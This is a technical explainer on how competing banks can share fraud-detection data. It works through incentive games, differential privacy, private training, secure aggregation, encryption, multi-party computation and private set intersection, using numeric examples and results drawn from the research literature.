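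| Compulsory sharing without incentives | All 7 | 0.438 | 21.4% | 56.4% |
| Voluntary sharing without incentives | 5 of 7 | 0.446 | 20.7% | 61.8% |
| Sharing with credits | All 7 | 0.471 | 10.4% | 87.3% |
| Ideal | All 7 | 0.496 | 6.8% | 100% |

With credits, welfare closes nearly three-quarters of the gap between working alone and the ideal. But this row uses the detection figures that Ni and colleagues report for truthful members, so it measures what honesty would be worth without testing whether the credits would produce it. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.5, which makes early warnings count for less, welfare fell to 69.2%.

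Forcing all seven members to join without incentives did worse than letting two stay out. Reluctant members may have sent poor reports while still bearing the burdens of taking part. Even so, compulsory sharing did slightly better than working alone.

### Can sharing be worse than working alone?

Ni and colleagues' main theoretical result, which they call the "backfiring mandate", is that if competition is intense enough, sharing without incentives leaves the banks worse off as a group than working alone. This didn't happen in their simulation, where voluntary sharing beat working alone by 8.1 points and compulsory sharing beat it by 2.7. It also didn't happen in their detection experiment, where AUPRC was 0.452 when all members scaled their parameters by 0.8, compared with 0.432 for banks working alone.

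The result is about voluntary sharing, despite its name, which is puzzling because a bank that loses by sharing could leave. Ni and colleagues make the same argument for the case where customers don't mind monitoring. They reason that voluntary sharing can't make members worse off, since members can always go back to working alone. Their model still allows this when competition becomes intense. The result makes more sense for banks that can't leave, or that have to act on the consortium's scores whether or not they trust them.

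Voluntary sharing could also leave every bank worse off than if the consortium had never existed. This could happen if a bank that stays out loses more as others join, because each bank may then join to protect itself. American lenders that stayed out of the PayNet credit bureau, for example, lost borrowers as it grew. In Ni and colleagues' model, though, a bank that stays out earns the same whatever the others do.

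The proof assumes that members' reports become almost useless as competition intensifies, and that a model built from distorted reports detects less than each bank's own model. Together, these assumptions come close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also assigns no customer-friction cost to a bank that works alone, even though its detector still stops innocent customers. In the deposit model, friction depends on how much a bank monitors its customers, whether or not it shares anything. Finally, the theorem on truthful reporting ties compliance costs to the combined score, but this proof ties them to each bank's own scores, which gives banks a stronger reason to underreport.

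Ni and colleagues defend the assumptions with a small example, in which two banks observe the same risk with some error and mix random noise into their reports. Sharing more of its observation hurts a bank more when competition is stronger, so when competition is very strong, both banks send only noise. Averaging the two reports halves the variance of the noise, so the average is less accurate than either bank's own observation if the noise has more than twice the variance of a bank's own error.

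The example gives a plausible reason why competition could make reports worthless. It doesn't explain why a bank would use a shared score that is pure noise when its own observation is better. A regulator could cause this by requiring banks to freeze accounts based on the score.

### The case for a duty to share

A duty to share stops members from leaving. In the earlier example of five banks, Bank A lost €10,000 by taking part, and its exit led the others to leave one after another. If the law had kept Bank A in, the five banks together would have gained €135,000 a year. A payment of €10,000 to Bank A would have achieved the same. Alkarmi and colleagues suggest such upfront payments for members that would do better alone, but Bank A could exaggerate its loss.

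Paying members according to what they contribute doesn't always keep them in the consortium. Alkarmi and colleagues show that when members' data differ, a bank paid by its Shapley value can still do better alone, even if its data helps others. They adapt another payment rule that avoids this under mild conditions, as long as no member's data makes another's model worse. The rule also requires at least three members to benefit from each member's data, which could be a problem for a small consortium.

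The deposit model provides another argument for compulsion. If Bank C alone monitors its customers more strictly, it loses deposits to its rivals, but if the law makes all five banks tighten monitoring equally, none of them gains an advantage. Ni and colleagues' welfare formula still subtracts a competitive cost when everyone shares, even though equal increases in monitoring cancel out in their formula for market shares. They use that cost to argue that even full sharing backfires under extreme competition.

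A duty to share also prevents banks from drawing suspicion by refusing. Pai and Roth point out that turning down an offer to share data can reveal something, because people with more to hide may ask a higher price. If most banks join and Bank C doesn't, its rivals may guess that its fraud figures are bad.

A duty to report does not guarantee useful reports. Argentine lenders had to rate their borrowers, and some distorted the ratings where the central bank would have had trouble proving it. Heavy penalties for failing to report can also cause overreporting. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that have to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. If the fines for missing a case are too high, banks also report transactions that are barely suspicious, and the authorities learn less even though they receive more reports.

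Inspections may help with both problems. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks before and after on-site visits by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. But these reports went to the authorities, and a bank may be less willing to give the same information to a competitor.

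A duty to share is easiest to enforce when an inspector can check what the bank sent against the bank's records. Inspectors can do this for payment counts or confirmed mule accounts. But to find out whether the bank lowered a risk score from 0.70 to 0.56 before sending it, an inspector would have to rerun the bank's model.

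## Differential privacy: what it hides and what it costs

When a bank secretly scales down its risk scores, the other members don't know how far to trust them. The bank could instead add random noise under published rules, so that everyone knows how accurate its figures are. Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much noise is enough. Its mathematical guarantee usually covers a single customer or payment, but a rival mostly wants to learn about the bank itself.

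### What the guarantee promises

Suppose a bank uses a randomised procedure M to turn its records into something it can publish. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

If ε and δ are small, changing one record hardly affects the chance of any output, so the output reveals little about that record. The factor e^ε limits how much the output can change a rival's beliefs, even if the rival knows every other record. The table shows these limits when δ is zero, for a rival who wonders whether a particular customer has committed fraud.

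| ε | Odds rise by at most a factor of | A belief of 0.1% rises to at most | A belief of 50% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% | 99.995% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee alone would allow a rival to go from a wild guess to near certainty. Real attacks usually achieve less, but the bank then has to rely on tests of known attacks instead of the mathematical guarantee.

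The δ term lets the guarantee fail occasionally. Researchers often set it at 10⁻⁵, which is too high for a large bank. A procedure that published each customer's full record with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition. With a million customers, it would publish about ten records.

### One customer or one bank

For example, a bank with one million customers, of whom 4,000 committed fraud last year, might want to publish the fraud count with ε = 1 and δ = 0. One customer can change the count by at most one, and statisticians call this maximum effect the sensitivity. The bank adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. Here the scale is 1, so the published count is typically wrong by about one case, such as 4,001 instead of 4,000.

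Record-level differential privacy works as intended here, because nobody can tell from this figure whether a particular builder is among the fraudsters. But it doesn't hide the bank's fraud rate. Every rival now knows that the rate is 0.4%, correct to about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. To blur it by 0.05 percentage points, the bank would need to add noise of about 500 cases, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.003.

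Institution-level differential privacy applies the same definition to datasets that differ in one member's entire data. Swapping all of a bank's records could change its fraud count by up to a million, so the noise would have to be about that large. A consortium can reduce the noise by agreeing to treat any fraud rate above 1% as 1%. Swapping a bank's data can then change its rate by at most one percentage point, but noise of that size still obscures a rate of 0.4%.

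An average is easier to protect, because each of the N members can change it by only 1/N points. The coordinator can add noise to the average (central noise), or each member can add noise to its own rate before sending it (local noise). The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the average, in percentage points, at ε = 1.

| Members | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
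| 5 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.045 |

With ten members and central noise, the consortium could hardly tell an average of 0.3% from one of 0.5%. With a thousand members the noise would be negligible, but consortia of organisations rarely have more than a hundred. Local noise is larger because each member has to add enough to hide its own rate. However, nobody else sees that rate, whereas a coordinator that adds central noise normally sees every member's rate.

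The guarantee can also cover a unit smaller than a bank, such as a single payment. If each payment is protected at ε = 0.1, a customer with 500 payments gets a much weaker guarantee, with an ε of 50. Li and colleagues tested whether a coordinator can tell which members hold a given person's data, and tried to prevent this with noise that protects everything about one person. With an ε of 22 for each person, the attack's accuracy fell by 36%, but the model lost 20% of its usefulness. In most of the settings they tried, neither this noise nor record-level noise prevented the attack.

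### Private training, step by step

A fraud model has thousands of parameters, and each training step uses many records. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits what each record can contribute to a step and then adds noise. For example, it would limit the contribution of Bank C's wire abroad, the payment that a reader could recover by division, before adding noise.

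1. The bank computes a separate gradient for each record in a batch. For the wire, the entries are −46.4 (amount), −36.0 (minutes since arrival), −1.6 (account age) and −0.8 (bias). The gradient's length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 58.8.
2. It shrinks any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1, the wire's entries become −0.790, −0.613, −0.027 and −0.014.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, where σ is the noise multiplier.
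4. It divides by the batch size and updates the model.
5. It records how much of the privacy budget the step has used, and stops when the budget runs out.

For a batch of B records with gradients g, the result is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping alone hides nothing about this payment, because it shrinks every entry by the same factor and the division still returns 58, 45 and 2. Noise stops the attack. With σ = 1, it might turn the amount entry into −1.09 and the bias entry into 0.59, and the division would then return a payment of about minus €1,900. The bank needs clipping to know how much noise is enough. In a batch of 1,000 records, the same noise changes each entry of the average by about 0.001.

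In the simplest accounting, the privacy budgets of successive rounds add up, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 10. A tighter method for Gaussian noise assigns each step a number μ. Telling from the step's output whether a given record was used is then at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from, when their centres are μ standard deviations apart. The total μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values, so 100 steps at μ = 0.1 give a total of 1. Choosing each batch at random lowers the total further, because any given record is left out of most steps.

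A consortium can get institution-level protection by clipping each member's whole update instead of each record's gradient. This works well for thousands of phones but badly for a few banks. Suppose an update has 10,000 parameters and length C, so a typical entry is C/100. With σ = 1, the noise in each entry of the average is C divided by the number of members. That is a fiftieth of a typical entry for 5,000 phones, but 20 times a typical entry for five banks.

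*Fed-RD* (Khan, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared adding noise to each party's contribution with adding it to the sum, under equal privacy guarantees, using synthetic payments spread across 16 banks. At the strictest setting, noise on the contributions cut AUPRC from 0.79 to 0.70, and noise on the sum cut it from 0.80 to 0.73.

### Why the limit on mutual information is loose

Differential privacy also limits mutual information, the measure that Ni and colleagues multiply by a price to get the leakage cost. When δ is zero, changing one record changes the logarithm of any output's probability by at most ε. Two datasets of n records differ in at most n of them, so going from one to the other changes the logarithm by at most nε. Mutual information is the average of such a logarithm, which gives

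$$I(X;Y)\;\le\; n\varepsilon \text{ nats}\;\approx\;1.44\,n\varepsilon\text{ bits}$$

For the bank that published its fraud count, n is a million and ε is 1, so the limit is 1.44 million bits. But a whole number between zero and a million contains at most 20 bits. If rivals had expected a rate of about 0.40%, give or take 0.15 points, they would learn about ten bits from the published count. The limit is correct but useless here because it allows for a procedure that reveals something different about every customer, while the count reveals one fact about all of them together.

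Institution-level protection treats the bank's whole dataset as a single record. At ε = 1, a reader can then learn at most 1.44 bits about the bank in total. At the €200,000 per bit assumed in an earlier example, the leakage would cost at most about €289,000. A consortium that wants to use ε to limit its members' leakage costs therefore has to choose institution-level protection.

### Methods designed for business secrets

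Lin and colleagues developed summary statistic privacy to protect secrets that no single record reveals, such as the mix of servers a cloud provider owns. They point out that ordinary differential privacy adds noise that averages to zero, so a reader can still estimate the mean. Some stricter definitions require the output to look nearly the same whatever data the company holds. These can require far more noise than hiding the secret alone, because two banks with the same fraud rate may differ in everything else, and the noise must hide those differences too.

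An alternative is to adjust the data so that the secret value moves to the middle of the fixed range it falls in, which limits an attacker's chance of guessing it closely. Suppose rivals think that a bank's fraud rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 1%, and the bank uses ranges 0.2 percentage points wide. If its true rate is 0.37%, which falls between 0.2% and 0.4%, it releases data with a rate of 0.3%. A rival's chance of guessing the true rate to within 0.02 points rises from 4% to 20%, compared with 100% if the bank had released the original data. The published rate is always within 0.1 points of the true rate.

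This does little harm to statistics but a lot of harm to a fraud model. With a million customers, the bank would have to remove 700 of its 3,700 fraud cases, the records that the other members most need. The ranges also reveal some changes over time. If the published rate jumps from 0.3% to 0.5% one month, rivals know that the true rate has just crossed 0.4%.

Government statisticians face a similar problem. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wages by industry and county, but withholds about 60% of some 3.6 million figures to protect individual businesses. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Disneyland Resort in California, which has about 36,000 employees. Adding just enough noise to hide one employee would still reveal the resort's size almost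 exactly, but hiding the whole resort would take so much noise that the regional figures would be meaningless. Earlier proposals gave large businesses a weaker privacy guarantee, which is hard to defend as policy.

Webb and colleagues assume that everyone knows the business exists, and try to stop readers from learning its figures too precisely. They put an interval around each true value and make the values inside it hard to tell apart. The interval they favour depends on the square root, which gives small businesses more protection in relative terms and large ones more in absolute terms. Suppose two fraud counts are "close" when their square roots differ by at most 5:

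| True count | Values that are hard to tell apart from it | Relative to the true count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 to 225 | −75% to +125% |
| 4,000 | 3,393 to 4,657 | −15% to +16% |
| 10,000 | 9,025 to 11,025 | −10% to +10% |

How hard it is to tell two counts apart depends on μ, the same number used in the accounting for private training. If μ is 1, a rival who tests whether the count is 4,000 or 4,657, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, detects the higher count at most 26% of the time. A bank with 4,000 cases could get this protection by adding noise of about 630 cases, or 0.063 percentage points of its fraud rate. That is almost the same as the 0.062 points that were best for Bank C when a leaked bit cost €200,000.

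This approach seems best suited to fraud rates and similar totals. Before using it to protect a model update, the consortium would have to define which updates count as close.

### What noise costs in detection

The financial-crime systems of 2023 and 2024 showed that noise can remove most of the benefit of sharing. *Privacy-Preserving Financial Anomaly Detection via Federated Learning & Multi-Party Computation* (Arora, Beams and colleagues, 2023) describes a Visa system that won a prize in a US–UK government competition. A payment network trained a model using private warnings that banks keep on their customers' accounts. AUPRC was 0.60 without the warnings and 0.79 with them. Adding enough noise that an attacker could only guess the warnings lowered AUPRC to 0.65, which removed about three-quarters of the gain. Like the work of Khan and colleagues, the paper reports the strength of the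 noise but no ε.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) is by Roth, Tickoo and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, JPMorgan, Bank of New York, Royal Bank of Canada and a security firm. They simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent, and every bank ran DP-SGD on its own records. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.920 without noise to 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. If precision and recall were equal, a bank with 1,000 frauds would catch 920, 879 or 791 of them.

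Even the strictest of these settings scored well above the 0.643 that the banks averaged alone. But each simulated bank had seen a different mix of fraud types, so the benefit of sharing was unusually large. In the synthetic laundering data described earlier, joint training improved AUPRC by anywhere from almost nothing to four points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but if noise at ε = 10 lowered performance about as much there as in Roth and colleagues' test, it could erase the whole gain.

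The loss in model performance also depends on what the banks share. Losavio and colleagues added noise to the payment counts that a bank discloses about an account, in a test where such counts were informative. The counts raised AUPRC by 0.047 without noise and by 0.042 with noise at ε = 0.1. The small drop is surprising because noise at that level has a standard deviation of about 28 payments, and no account had more than 80. Each prediction used counts from 16 accounts, so much of the noise probably averaged out.

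In one test, richer summaries of an account raised AUPRC by 0.147 without noise. With noise, they did worse than sharing nothing, even at a worst-case ε of about 195, which guarantees practically nothing. Losavio and colleagues also calculated a narrower guarantee that covers only changes of a typical size. In another test, the summaries were still useful when the figure for this guarantee was 3.55 for a single release, but repeated releases raised it to 74.7.

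| What the members share | Unit protected | ε | Result without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment counts | One payment, one release | 0.1 | AUPRC gain of 0.047 | Gain of 0.042 |
| Payment counts | One payment, one release | 0.01 | AUPRC gain of 0.047 | Gain of 0.004 |
| Account summaries | One payment, one release | About 195 | AUPRC gain of 0.147 | A loss |
| Model updates, five banks | One record, all of training | 50 | F1 of 0.920 | 0.889 |
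| Model updates, five banks | One record, all of training | 10 | F1 of 0.920 | 0.879 |
| Model updates, five banks | One record, all of training | 1 | F1 of 0.920 | 0.791 |

None of these results involves protecting a bank as a whole. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) comes closest. It reports a simulation of 20 institutions, five of them hostile, with noise added to each whole update. Under a method that discards extreme updates, the noise cut F1 by about 70%, from 0.393 to 0.119. Nayak's formula puts ε at about 9, but it assumes that each institution takes part in one round out of 20, when all of them take part in every round. Without that assumption, the formula gives about 186, which guarantees almost no privacy. The test is also a poor stand-in for fraud, because 30% of its cases were positive and fraud is much rarer.

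Noise can protect against a particular attack even when the formal guarantee is weak or missing. In *DPxFin*, Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect money laundering on the IBM benchmark, then tried to reconstruct records from the model updates. The attack was 92.9% accurate without noise and 58.5% accurate with it. Some of the remaining accuracy probably came from values that were easy to guess, because two of the twelve columns are the year and the month, which hardly vary in this data.

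The paper reports no ε, and the way the data was prepared would complicate calculating or interpreting one. To balance the data, the researchers blended real laundering cases to create about 500 artificial records for every real one. A guarantee that covers one record in the enlarged dataset is much weaker for a customer whose real record also helped shape hundreds of artificial ones.

### Why rare fraud suffers most

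*Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism* and similar work on rare classes explain why it is hard to train fraud detection models privately. In a batch of 1,000 payments with a fraud rate of 0.4%, only four are fraudulent. Clipping limits each payment's contribution to the model update to C, so those four contribute at most 4C together, while the noise is as large as it would be if half the batch were fraudulent. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that, for a simple type of network, privacy adds more error for groups that make up a smaller share of the data.

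The usual remedy for rare classes is to give them more weight, for example by multiplying each fraud case's gradient by 200. Clipping undoes this by cutting the enlarged gradient back to C. If the bank applies the weights after clipping, one record can have 200 times as much influence, and the noise has to grow to match. According to *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), class weights worked well in ordinary training but severely underperformed with DP-SGD in a 2024 test.

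Larger batches help, since a batch of 100,000 payments contains about 400 frauds and needs no more noise than a batch of 1,000. The training method may also matter. In tests on artificial data, *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) found that private gradient descent had trouble learning rare classes, while a private version of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, could learn them if the noise was small enough. Both remedies favour large banks, which can use large batches. At a small bank with 40 confirmed cases, the noise might hide the pattern the bank hoped to contribute.

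### Who chooses the noise

A member's own noise protects only that member, but it makes the shared model worse for everyone. Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2017), in *Together or Alone*, represent this as a game between two players that each choose a level of protection p between 0 and 1. Player n's payoff is

$$u_n = B_n\, b\big(\theta_n,\Phi_n(p_1,p_2)\big) - C_n\, c(p_n)$$

Here θ is the player's prediction error when it trains alone, Φ is its error after joint training, and b is the benefit of the improvement. The function c is the privacy loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as p rises. B and C are the weights the player gives to accuracy and privacy. The benefit depends on both players' noise, but the privacy loss depends only on the player's own.

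In the simplest equilibrium, nobody collaborates. If one player sends pure noise, joint training is no better than training alone, so the other player has no reason to reveal anything. For other equilibria, Pejó and colleagues define the Price of Privacy as the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the players give up. If two banks could gain ten points of accuracy between them without noise but gain only four with the noise they choose, the Price of Privacy is 0.6.

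The problem gets worse as more members join. Suppose N banks estimate their average fraud rate, and bank i adds noise with variance σᵢ². Each bank's cost is

$$a\,\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{N^2}+\frac{k}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The first term is the harm from an inaccurate average, and the second is the harm from the bank's own leakage. A bank that considers only its own cost chooses a variance of N√(k/a). The best variance for the banks as a group is √(Nk/a), which is smaller by a factor of √N. The table uses €10,000 for both a and k, with noise measured in tenths of a percentage point.

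| Banks | Noise in the average if each bank chooses | Noise in the average if they agree | Cost per bank if each chooses | Cost per bank if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | €12,500 | €10,000 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | €11,100 | €6,700 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | €10,400 | €4,000 |

When each bank chooses how much noise to add, the average never becomes more accurate, no matter how many banks join. Each new bank reduces the effect of any one bank's noise on the average, so all the banks add more. This fits Bassily and colleagues' finding that inefficiency comes mainly from members' freedom to choose their own ε rather than their freedom to stay out.

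Real banks could behave even worse than this, because a bank that draws its own noise, like one that underreports, can correct the average for what it added, so the noise harms only its competitors. Pejó and colleagues leave rivalry out of their model and suggest it as a topic for future work. Central noise removes this incentive because no member knows what noise the coordinator drew.

If a consortium let its members choose their own noise levels instead of fixing one in its rules, the outcome would be hard to predict. *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that when each member sets its own ε, an equilibrium exists but is impractical to compute for realistic numbers of members. A consortium could also reward members that add less noise, and *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) proposes an artificial currency for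 this.

In Kanagavelu and colleagues' scheme, the coordinator assigns noise according to each member's reputation, which depends on how close its update is to the average. Members with the best reputations add only a fifth of the standard noise. But the formula gives the member furthest from the average a reputation of zero, so its update has no weight in the shared model. Like the penalty for unusual updates, this would put Bank C at a disadvantage for discovering the mule accounts.

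### Can rivals average the noise away?

Colin-Mourre and colleagues leave noise out of their contracts between competitors because they doubt that it works. They argue that when firms share many noisy records from the same distribution, the recipient can estimate the noise and build accurate predictors of the underlying data. A firm therefore can't use noise to limit how much its data helps a rival.

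Noise added to individual records protects each record but can leave aggregate statistics exposed. Suppose a bank shares a fraud label for each of its million customers and protects each label at ε = 1 by reporting the true label with a probability of 73% and the opposite label otherwise. Any single label is deniable. But the noise averages out across the million labels, so a rival that knows the 73% probability can correct for it and estimate the bank's fraud rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. Private training relies on the same averaging, because a model could learn nothing if the noise never cancelled out.

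If a bank publishes its fraud rate once, with a single draw of noise scaled to mask the whole bank's data, a rival can't average the noise away. The rival also can't get around the privacy guarantee by combining the figure with other data, because no calculation on a published result can weaken its guarantee.

The objection applies again when releases are repeated. If a bank published an unchanged rate 100 times, with fresh noise each time, its rivals could average the results and reduce the noise to a tenth of its original size. Budget accounting tracks this cumulative loss of privacy, and a consortium that sets ε for each round without adding up the rounds is open to this attack. Losavio and colleagues avoid one version of the problem by sending every recipient the same noisy count, so banks gain nothing by comparing what they received.

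Reusing the same noise over time would be a mistake. If a bank's true rate rose from 0.4% to 0.8%, the published figure would also rise by exactly 0.4 percentage points, so rivals would know how much the rate had changed, even though they still wouldn't know the rate itself.

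## Hiding who sent what: secure aggregation, encryption and intermediaries

Adding noise protects a bank by making its figures less accurate. Cryptography can hide a bank's update from the coordinator without changing the shared model. But the members still receive that model, and in a consortium of five banks, each bank can learn a good deal from it about the other four.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the members' updates. In the first example of joint training, Banks A, B and C contributed 0.60, 0.27 and 0.40 to one parameter, for a total of 1.27. The banks multiply these by 100 to get 60, 27 and 40. Each pair of banks then agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 999, called a mask, which one bank adds to its number and the other subtracts. The masks are 412 for A and B, 835 for A and C, and 290 for B and C. Before sending its result,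 each bank adds or subtracts multiples of 1,000 until the result lies between 0 and 999.

| Bank | Contribution | Masks | Result | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +412 +835 | 1,307 | 307 |
| B | 27 | −412 +290 | −95 | 905 |
| C | 40 | −835 −290 | −1,085 | 915 |
| Sum | 127 | 0 | 127 | 2,127, which becomes 127 |

Whatever Bank C contributes, the number it sends is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, so the coordinator learns nothing from 915 alone. The masks have to change every round. If Bank C used the same ones twice, the coordinator could subtract one message from the other and see exactly how the bank's contribution had changed. In practice, each pair agrees on a key once and generates all its masks from that key. Each member can also add a little noise before masking, so that the total is noisy enough to protect the members while the coordinator still sees no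 individual figure.

If Bank B's connection fails after the others have sent their numbers, its masks don't cancel and the total is useless. The standard version of the method lets the remaining members rebuild the missing masks from pieces they exchanged beforehand.

### How many members it takes to hide one

Even with masks, a member can subtract its own contribution from the total, which in a consortium of two reveals the rival's exact update. In a consortium of three, Bank A can do the same to Bank C if Bank B helps. Once Bank B reveals its 0.27, the two can work out Bank C's 0.40 and divide it by Bank C's 20% share of the records to get the parameter of 2.0 that the masks were meant to hide.

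Each member that colludes leaves fewer for the others to hide among. Under Elkordy and colleagues' assumption that all updates are Gaussian with the same spread, the formula for leakage from a sum gives these figures for a consortium of five:

| Members pooling their knowledge | Members left to hide among | Leakage about each of them, in bits per parameter per round |
|---|---|---|
| None (the coordinator alone) | 5 | 0.16 |
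| 1 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | The exact update |

Collusion needn't involve a conspiracy. Two members might merge, or hire the same contractor to run their training.

A bank that leaves is exposed in the same way as one that joins late, because the others can compare the shared model before and after. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) suggests that members should join or leave only in groups, which would be hard to arrange among five banks.

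### Working out the parts from the totals

When different members take part in different rounds, the totals form a set of equations. Suppose each bank contributes the same amount every time, and the coordinator sees these three totals:

$$A+B=0.87\qquad B+C=0.67\qquad A+C=1.00$$

Adding them and halving the result gives 1.27 for all three banks. Subtracting the first total leaves Bank C's 0.40.

Real updates change from round to round, and each has thousands of entries, so solving for all of them produces large errors. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, reduced the problem to one number per member:

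1. In each round, the coordinator uses its own data to produce example updates with and without the property it is looking for. From these it learns a weight for every entry, so that the weighted sum of an update's entries is a score for the property.
2. It applies the same weights to the total update. Because the score is a weighted sum, the score of the total equals the total of the members' scores.
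3. After many rounds with different participants, it estimates each member's typical score by regression.
4. It then looks for the set of members with the property that best explains the totals, relying most on the rounds in which the two kinds of example were easiest to tell apart.

To carry out the attack, the coordinator needs similar data of its own and a list of who took part in each round. Nobody can detect the attack because the coordinator follows all the rules. A member that knows who took part could carry out the same attack using the shared models.

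Kerkouche and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects. There were 50 members, ten of which took part in each of 300 rounds. Five members had the property, which was having a particular image in the training data in one test and sending updates meant to damage the model in the others. The F1 score for identifying those five members was 0.69 in the worst setting. For the particular image, it peaked at 0.79 and 0.86 in two of the settings. The method generally needed about 100 rounds, twice the number of members.

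These tests probably exaggerate the danger to a bank's individual payments. Some members had only 25 images, so one image noticeably changed their updates, and the attack weakened when they had more. One payment among Bank C's 2 million would barely change its updates. A move into a new line of business might be detectable, since Kerkouche and colleagues expect the method to work for any property that a weighted sum can detect. They didn't test that kind of change, however.

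A simple defence is to require every member to take part in every round. The coordinator then sees only A + B + C, however long training lasts, and can't separate the three. But everyone has to wait if one bank's system is down, because skipping that bank for a round would give the coordinator a total without the bank's contribution, which it could compare with the totals from other rounds.

### Other ways to hide an update

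Homomorphic encryption lets a coordinator calculate with numbers it can't read. In the Paillier system, for example, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum:

$$\text{Enc}(a)\times\text{Enc}(b)=\text{Enc}(a+b)$$

The protection depends on who has the decryption key. If all the banks have it, any bank that obtains Bank C's message can read it. A safer arrangement splits the key so that several members have to cooperate to decrypt the total. Some systems also allow encrypted numbers to be multiplied, which is enough to run a whole model, but they are far slower than computing on unencrypted numbers.

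In multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Bank C could split its 40 into two random-looking shares, 713 and 327, which add up to 1,040, or 40 once the thousands are dropped. It sends one share to each of two servers. Each server adds up the shares it has received from all the banks, and the two totals together give 127. The servers can also compare and multiply hidden numbers, but this requires them to exchange many more messages. If the servers' operators pool the shares, they can read every bank's number.

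Arora and colleagues used this approach in the Visa system described earlier. For each payment, the network calculates two model updates, one as if the receiving account were normal and one as if its bank had put a warning on it. The network, the receiving bank and a third party then jointly select the correct update without revealing the warning. To check a new payment, the network runs the model both ways, and a similar procedure returns the correct answer. If the two answers differ, the network can tell from the one it receives whether the account has a warning. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the answer itself depends on the warning.

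Secure hardware does the calculation in a protected part of a processor, called an enclave, which even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running, which the banks check before they send any data. The program can run at close to normal speed and can examine each update. But enclaves have had serious flaws. In 2018, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's enclaves with an attack called Foreshadow.

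The simplest option is a trusted intermediary that sees everything and promises by contract to keep it secret. It can check each contribution and question a bank about it. But a break-in or a dishonest employee could expose all the members at once.

| Method | What the operator sees | Main cost | Whom the members still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | The total | Extra data to send, which grows with the model | The other members not to collude |
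| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted numbers | Slow calculation and larger messages | Whoever has the key or its parts |
| Multi-party computation | Random-looking shares | Many messages between servers | The server operators not to collude |
| Secure hardware | The agreed result | Special chips and checks on the program | The chip maker and the program's authors |
| Trusted intermediary | Everything | Audits and contracts | The intermediary, its staff and its security |

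None of these methods hides the result from the members who receive it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes that in medical research, secure aggregation hides the messages between institutions but does not limit what the published result reveals about a patient.

### Matching flags without exchanging lists

Private set intersection lets two banks find the customers on both their lists without revealing the rest to each other. Suppose Bank A has flagged companies 4 and 7, and Bank C has flagged companies 7 and 9. Bank A's secret is 3, so it raises each company's number to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Bank C does the same with its own secret, 5. They exchange the results, and each bank repeats the calculation on the numbers it received, using its own secret.

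| Company | Flagged by | Bank A's code | Bank C's code | Code after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 18 | | 3 |
| 7 | A and C | 21 | 17 | 14 |
| 9 | C | | 8 | 6 |

The order of the steps doesn't matter, so company 7 ends up as 14 on both lists and the banks can see the match. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent, so nobody can work backwards to the secrets. Neither bank can produce the final codes alone, which avoids the weakness of a shared key.

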